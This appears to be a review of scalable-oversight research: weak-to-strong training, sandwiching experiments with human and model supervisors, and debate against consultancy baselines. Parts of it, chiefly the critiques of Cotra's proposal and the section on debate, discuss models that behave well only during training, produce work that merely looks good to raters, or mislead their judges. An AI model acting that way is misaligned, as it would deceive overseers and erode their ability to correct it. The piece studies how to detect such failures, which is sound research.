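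The need for labelled data limits where the method could be used. The labels don't have to come from the target dataset, so people could label problems they understand and apply the network to harder ones. But the network became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. In the chess experiments, it learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection. Someone supervising a new kind of superhuman work might not have a labelled task similar enough for the network to learn from.

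A human supervisor also has no activations for a network to read. The network would have to predict people's mistakes from other evidence, such as how long they took, how confident they were or what kind of question it was. The researchers suggest testing the approach on noisy human labels, but all their experiments used language models as teachers.

They also offer a way to decide how many labels to keep, which requires correct labels for a small sample of the target data itself. For a given trust threshold, the true error rate among the trusted labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

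observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of sampled labels above the threshold. With 200 such labels and 95% confidence, the second term is about 8.7 percentage points. People who wanted to guarantee an error rate of at most 10% would therefore need to find no more than two errors among the 200. With 1,000 labels, they could accept up to 61.

The guarantee applies to a threshold chosen in advance, and comparing many thresholds weakens it. It also assumes the checked labels are a fair sample of all the labels. If people can check only the easier questions, the guarantee does not cover the error rate on the rest.

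## Sandwiching with people: stated limits and later experiments

Weak-to-strong experiments don't involve people, so they can't show which mistakes people would make when judging a capable model's work, or whether help from a model would prevent those mistakes. Sandwiching experiments can, but most only measure how well people answer questions with a model's help and don't train the model on those answers.

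### Cotra's proposal and its critics

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, but when asked for medical advice, it tended to imitate a random internet user. It might have been able to give better advice than its supervisors, but nobody had a simple training signal that would bring this out. Cotra suggested helping people less capable than the model reach the same judgements as people more capable than it. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, or poor writers might train a model to write a good mystery story.

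She argued for the long-term value of this work partly by induction. If the same kinds of help worked in several subjects and for supervisors of different abilities, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that people can reward only what they notice. A model trained on their feedback learns to produce work that looks good to them, and a project that measures success by the same feedback will miss the problem. He found sandwiching promising because the experts could expose this failure, as long as they and their data stayed entirely out of training. But he thought there was an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution that worked across subjects without major conceptual progress.

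Wentworth compared the problem to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected that an owner who also knew the law would write a better contract than the two together. Cotra agreed that the experts must stay out of training. She replied that attempts at sandwiching might produce conceptual progress, and that too few people had worked on the problem for anyone to know how hard it was.

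Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commented on a draft of the proposal. He worried that most of the effort would go into engineering for one particular task, and preferred to work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know. Cotra answered that she wanted a useful result only as a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. She thought a project to make models honest might drift towards errors that people can easily spot, which Hubinger found persuasive.

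Eliezer Yudkowsky saw some value in methods that stop a model from fooling gullible people, with less gullible people checking the result. But he warned that the methods might work only under conditions that would not hold for a more capable system. For instance, the model might be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or the researchers might have optimized it only a little. He wanted researchers to list such conditions. Cotra accepted that her suggested projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well only during training. She expected milder versions of that behaviour to appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

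### The first test with people

Bowman and colleagues ran their proof of concept with ten people hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other five answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

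Each participant answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then 100 different ones without it. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
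| People with the assistant, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant's best score on both tasks. But with only 100 questions, a score could shift by up to about 8 points in either direction depending on which questions happened to come up.

The expert scores come from other work. The MMLU score is a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the QuALITY "experts" were people who answered without a time limit and so had time to read the story.

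On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. The assistant usually accepted corrections, which helped when participants were right, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

On QuALITY, participants independently checked the assistant's claims by asking for quotations and looking for them in the story. On MMLU, they could rely only on their own knowledge and the assistant's consistency.

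### Two relaxations and six limits

Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's proposal in two ways. First, participants could only talk to the model, whereas in the original design they could also train it. Bowman and colleagues consider success under this restriction nearly as good as success in the full design, because people's answers could later serve as training data. But the experiment did not include training a model on those answers, the step that weak-to-strong experiments study. About a quarter of the assisted answers were wrong, and the experiment does not show what a model would learn from them.

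The second relaxation was to use an answer key instead of experts. This made scoring easy, but it meant nobody measured how well the same assistant could do under expert supervision.

Bowman and colleagues also give six reasons not to conclude that their method would be good enough to oversee more capable systems. Each reason affects a different conclusion.

| Stated limit | Conclusion it weakens |
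|---|---|
| The questions were unambiguous and multiple-choice, and nobody trained the model further | The method would work on open-ended tasks or produce a better model |
| Participants saw the correct answer after each question | People can tell when their method is reliable enough to use |
| Participants got only what the assistant would say when asked | These scores are close to the best that people could achieve with this model |
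| The results exclude the two strongest participants | Assistance helps people in general |
| Participants were sometimes very confident and wrong | The method is safe for high-stakes decisions |
| Similar multiple-choice questions are common on the web | The method would work on tasks unlike those in the model's training |

Revealing the answers probably did not raise the scores much. Assisted accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions. Participants also answered the assisted questions first, so anything they learned from the answers would have helped them more in the unassisted condition.

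More seriously, revealing the answers removed one of the hardest parts of oversight. Participants could see which of their strategies worked, whereas people supervising a superhuman model would have to decide for themselves when to trust a strategy. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants in later experiments practise on a different task instead.

The two excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above the assistant's best scores. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, still below the assistant's best, so the exclusions don't explain why the assistant outperformed people working alone. But they make it harder to tell whether assistance fails to help, or even harms, people who are better than the model.

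Participants' confidence was unreliable on the hardest cases. When the weighted vote gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was correct 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims because the assistant sounded sure and they had no way to check them.

The last limit is a form of pretraining leakage, and like the revealed answers and the exclusions, it could make the method look better than it is. The third limit could make it look worse, because a better way of getting information out of the model might have raised the scores. An argument that relies on all the biases having the same direction is therefore harder to make here than for the two disanalogies named in the weak-to-strong paper.

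### How much of the gain came from judging the model

People might do better with an assistant because they can tell when it is wrong, or just because they know some things it doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data to find out which explanation fits.

On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. The difference was larger (3.6 versus 5.8) in a second dataset from the same researchers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. If so, they could have beaten both the assistant's score and their own unaided score without being good at evaluating its answers.

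The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong. A rough calculation supports the explanation better. Suppose participants knew the answers to some MMLU questions and guessed among the four options on the others. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they deferred to the assistant on the remaining 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would score

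0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The real score was 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people know when they know an answer, and that the assistant does equally well whether or not they know the answer. Neither assumption is quite true, but the result shows that simple deference could account for nearly all of the gain on MMLU.

For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on that task. Participants may have done better than by deference alone because they could check the assistant's claims against the story.

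An advantage that comes from a user and a model knowing different things will shrink as models learn more. If a model knows everything its user does, a user who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest will score the same as one who defers on every question.

### When people know that the model is usually right

A supervisor improves on a model by correcting its wrong answers, but can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, and the supervisor corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, their combined accuracy is

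a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than the model's own accuracy only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·s. With a model that is right 75% of the time, supervisors have to correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they spoil right ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they have to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times that rate.

An experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how difficult this can be. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. They gave an initial answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The instructions included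 the strategies Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's direct answers, and the difference was statistically significant.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants answered 72 of these (38%) correctly. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the other cases. They therefore gained about 9 percentage points by correcting the model and lost about 13 by rejecting its right answers.

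Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

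Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before starting the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit. A further analysis found that they did better specifically when the model's direct answer was wrong, but that analysis was unplanned, so the result needs replication.

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer written by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check the answer.

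| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, web research and GPT-4's list of questions | 73% |
| Web research only (10 people, not randomly assigned) | 73% |

The list of questions did not help, perhaps partly because the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and had somewhat different instructions.

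Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who confirms one true statement in a faulty argument may come to trust its conclusion more. Convincing but misleading web pages could have had the same effect. Randomly assigning some participants to do the research before seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate the two explanations.

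The scores of the ten people who worked without AI varied much more than the others' scores. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered people's scores. But the assisted participants' scores clustered around 74%, close to GPT-4's own 75%, as we would expect if they mostly deferred to it.

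### Debate and the choice of baseline

A debate between two copies of a model helps a judge only if true answers are easier to defend convincingly than false ones. In their review of earlier work, Recchia et al. report that Michael et al. (2023) and Khan et al. (2024) both found that judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer.

In these experiments, researchers assign the adviser a side to argue, and that side is correct only half of the time. A judge who always trusts the adviser therefore scores 50%. Khan and colleagues found that more capable advisers persuaded judges more often, so judges became less accurate as the advisers improved.

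Researchers use the term open consultancy for a setup in which a model argues for the answer it prefers, as it does in everyday use. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 90%. A debate that leads judges to the right answer 80% of the time would easily beat ordinary consultancy but lose to open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method gave human judges an advantage over open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

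The right baseline depends on the concern. Consultancy with assigned sides is useful for studying advisers that may be trying to mislead people, and it produces enough wrong answers to study. Open consultancy shows whether a method improves on simply trusting the model, but a very accurate model makes few errors to catch.

Average accuracy can also misrepresent an oversight method's value. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a method corrects 60% of its wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Overall accuracy falls to about 93%. A developer might still want to use the method if the errors it corrected were dangerous and the ones it introduced only caused delay. Reporting results separately for the model's right and wrong answers would show this trade-off.

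Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates and compared the results with several baselines. The strongest baseline was "double consultancy", which is similar to the arguments for both answers in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. The benefit of a debate may therefore come more from hearing both sides than from the exchange between them.

Judges outside the laboratory may also have an opinion before the debate starts. Recchia and colleagues give the example of people assessing whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. These judges already know the model's answer and that it is usually right about other things, and their employer may prefer a positive result. An experiment with neutral judges who don't know which answer the model favours would miss this source of error.

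### Models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Bowman suggested "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker model takes the place of the non-experts. This makes sandwiching more like the weak-to-strong design, but the weaker model still uses an oversight method to judge the stronger one rather than simply labeling data for it.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges to compare oversight methods across many tasks. Recchia and colleagues report that these judges did not consistently do better overall with debate than with open consultancy when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. They did better with debate when that model was wrong and worse when it was right. People in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment similarly benefited from seeing both arguments when the model was wrong, but did no worse when it was right.

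The similarity is some evidence that experiments with model judges can predict which methods will help people. The evidence is limited because the two studies used different tasks and procedures, and effects in the same direction can differ in size. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models, but the bias could still affect models and people on different questions.

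Using models as judges makes it easy to test how oversight changes with the judge's ability. In Engels and colleagues' debate game, more capable models were better judges, but Recchia and colleagues note that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The better judges may have known more of the answers. If so, their advantage could disappear on questions that are hard for them too.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* goes further and uses models for most of the roles in its experiments. The task is to write a requirements document for a website. A user starts with a vague request, such as a platform for sharing recipes, and an AI agent breaks it into a tree of smaller decisions. The agent mostly asks the user to choose between options or rank them, but the user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. After each set of questions, the agent summarises what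 it has learned and revises the rest of the tree.

The researchers took 37 real websites and had a model write a requirements document for each one to represent what the users wanted. A second model then played the user, and a third checked how many of the original requirements appeared in the new document.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
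|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The structured questions scored highest with all three models. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini, measured against free conversation, which scored lower than no conversation. Compared with no conversation, the structured questions improved scores by about 19% for Gemini, 4% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5. With a simple average of Gemini's scores on the five parts of the document, its improvement over free conversation would be about 31% instead of 54%.

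This experiment resembles Wentworth's example of the business owner and the lawyer, because the user knows what they want but lacks the expertise to specify it. However, the simulated user had the complete list of requirements from the start and only had to recognise the right option. A real person might not think of many of the requirements until the agent asked, and might choose badly.

The researchers tested the simulated users against real interactions, and the structured method also did better when people judged the finished websites. But these results are more informative about whether people can communicate what they want than about whether they can catch a model's mistakes. Someone could approve every choice in a requirements document and still be unable to tell whether the finished program was secure.

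### When the experts are no longer better

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model at the task. Once a model matches or exceeds them, they can no longer reliably tell whether a supervision method has succeeded.

Suppose the experts are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the model is right on 95%, with independent errors. They will agree on 86% of the questions, so if the researchers use the experts' answers as the answer key, the model will appear 86% accurate. A model trained to copy the experts perfectly would appear 100% accurate, although its real accuracy would be 90%. The experiment would then favour methods that make the model imitate the experts' mistakes.

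Another problem is that non-experts' own knowledge adds less as the model improves. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. When people were better at a task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, they typically did worse together than the AI alone. Most of these experiments were not about oversight, and the average result was less negative in the most recent ones.

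Researchers can keep using the sandwiching design for a while by limiting what the non-experts see instead of choosing a subject they don't know. QuALITY did this with a time limit. Any competent reader with enough time could then provide the reference answer, even if the model was much more capable than the participants in other ways. The same approach could work with a long contract or a large set of records. But people who lack time or information may behave differently from people who can't understand the work however long they study it.

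Another option is to use tasks whose answer key doesn't depend on expert judgement, such as forecasts that can be checked against later events or programs that can be thoroughly tested, so the model can be better than every expert. But supervisors have the least need for a new method on such tasks, since they can eventually check the answers in the same way. For moral and political questions, there may be no agreed group of experts, as one critic of Cotra's proposal pointed out.

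Without a reliable reference, researchers would have to rely on Cotra's inductive argument that methods which work at several levels of ability will probably keep working. They could test this while experts still outperform the model, by giving the same model and the same help to schoolchildren, university students and graduates in a subject. If assisted accuracy stayed high as the gap between person and model widened, the argument would be stronger. If accuracy fell steadily, researchers could at least estimate how large a gap the method could handle. Neither result would rule out a sudden change in the model's behaviour once nobody could check its work.

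### What people add to the weak-to-strong design

In sandwiching, the supervision errors come from real people instead of a small model. They include errors the supervised model causes by persuading people of something false. The weak-to-strong design rules out such errors because its labels are fixed.

The supervised model learned from human writing, so it may also be good at predicting its human supervisors. This makes sandwiching a more realistic setting for testing imitation saliency, but any tendency to copy people's errors would show up only if researchers trained the model on people's answers.

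Recchia and colleagues tried twice to transfer participants' methods to a model. They first showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations and told it to use the same approach on 72 new questions. The most successful participant's conversations raised its accuracy on these from the normal 75% to 84.9%, but this was the best of 192 results, so luck may have contributed. The researchers also think that these unusually long conversations helped mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider its answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two most accurate people in the second experiment had done their research. This did not improve on asking GPT-4o the questions directly.

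Besides leakage, other disanalogies remain in the sandwiching experiments. The developers had trained the assistants to be helpful, and the assistants had no known reason to mislead their users. The gap between supervisor and model is also limited, because the experts must still be more capable than the model.

A combined experiment could use people's assisted answers as the weak labels. Researchers would train copies of the same model on those answers, on people's unassisted answers, on equally accurate labels from a small model, and on correct labels. They could then calculate PGR with people as the supervisors and see whether assistance still helped after training.

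The assisted labels might be worse for training than their accuracy suggests. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave about 223 wrong final answers, 120 of which matched the model's own wrong answer. A student trained on such labels would be trained to repeat many of its own mistakes. If students gain less from supervisors who share their mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, an assistant that makes people more accurate could also make their labels less useful for training it.
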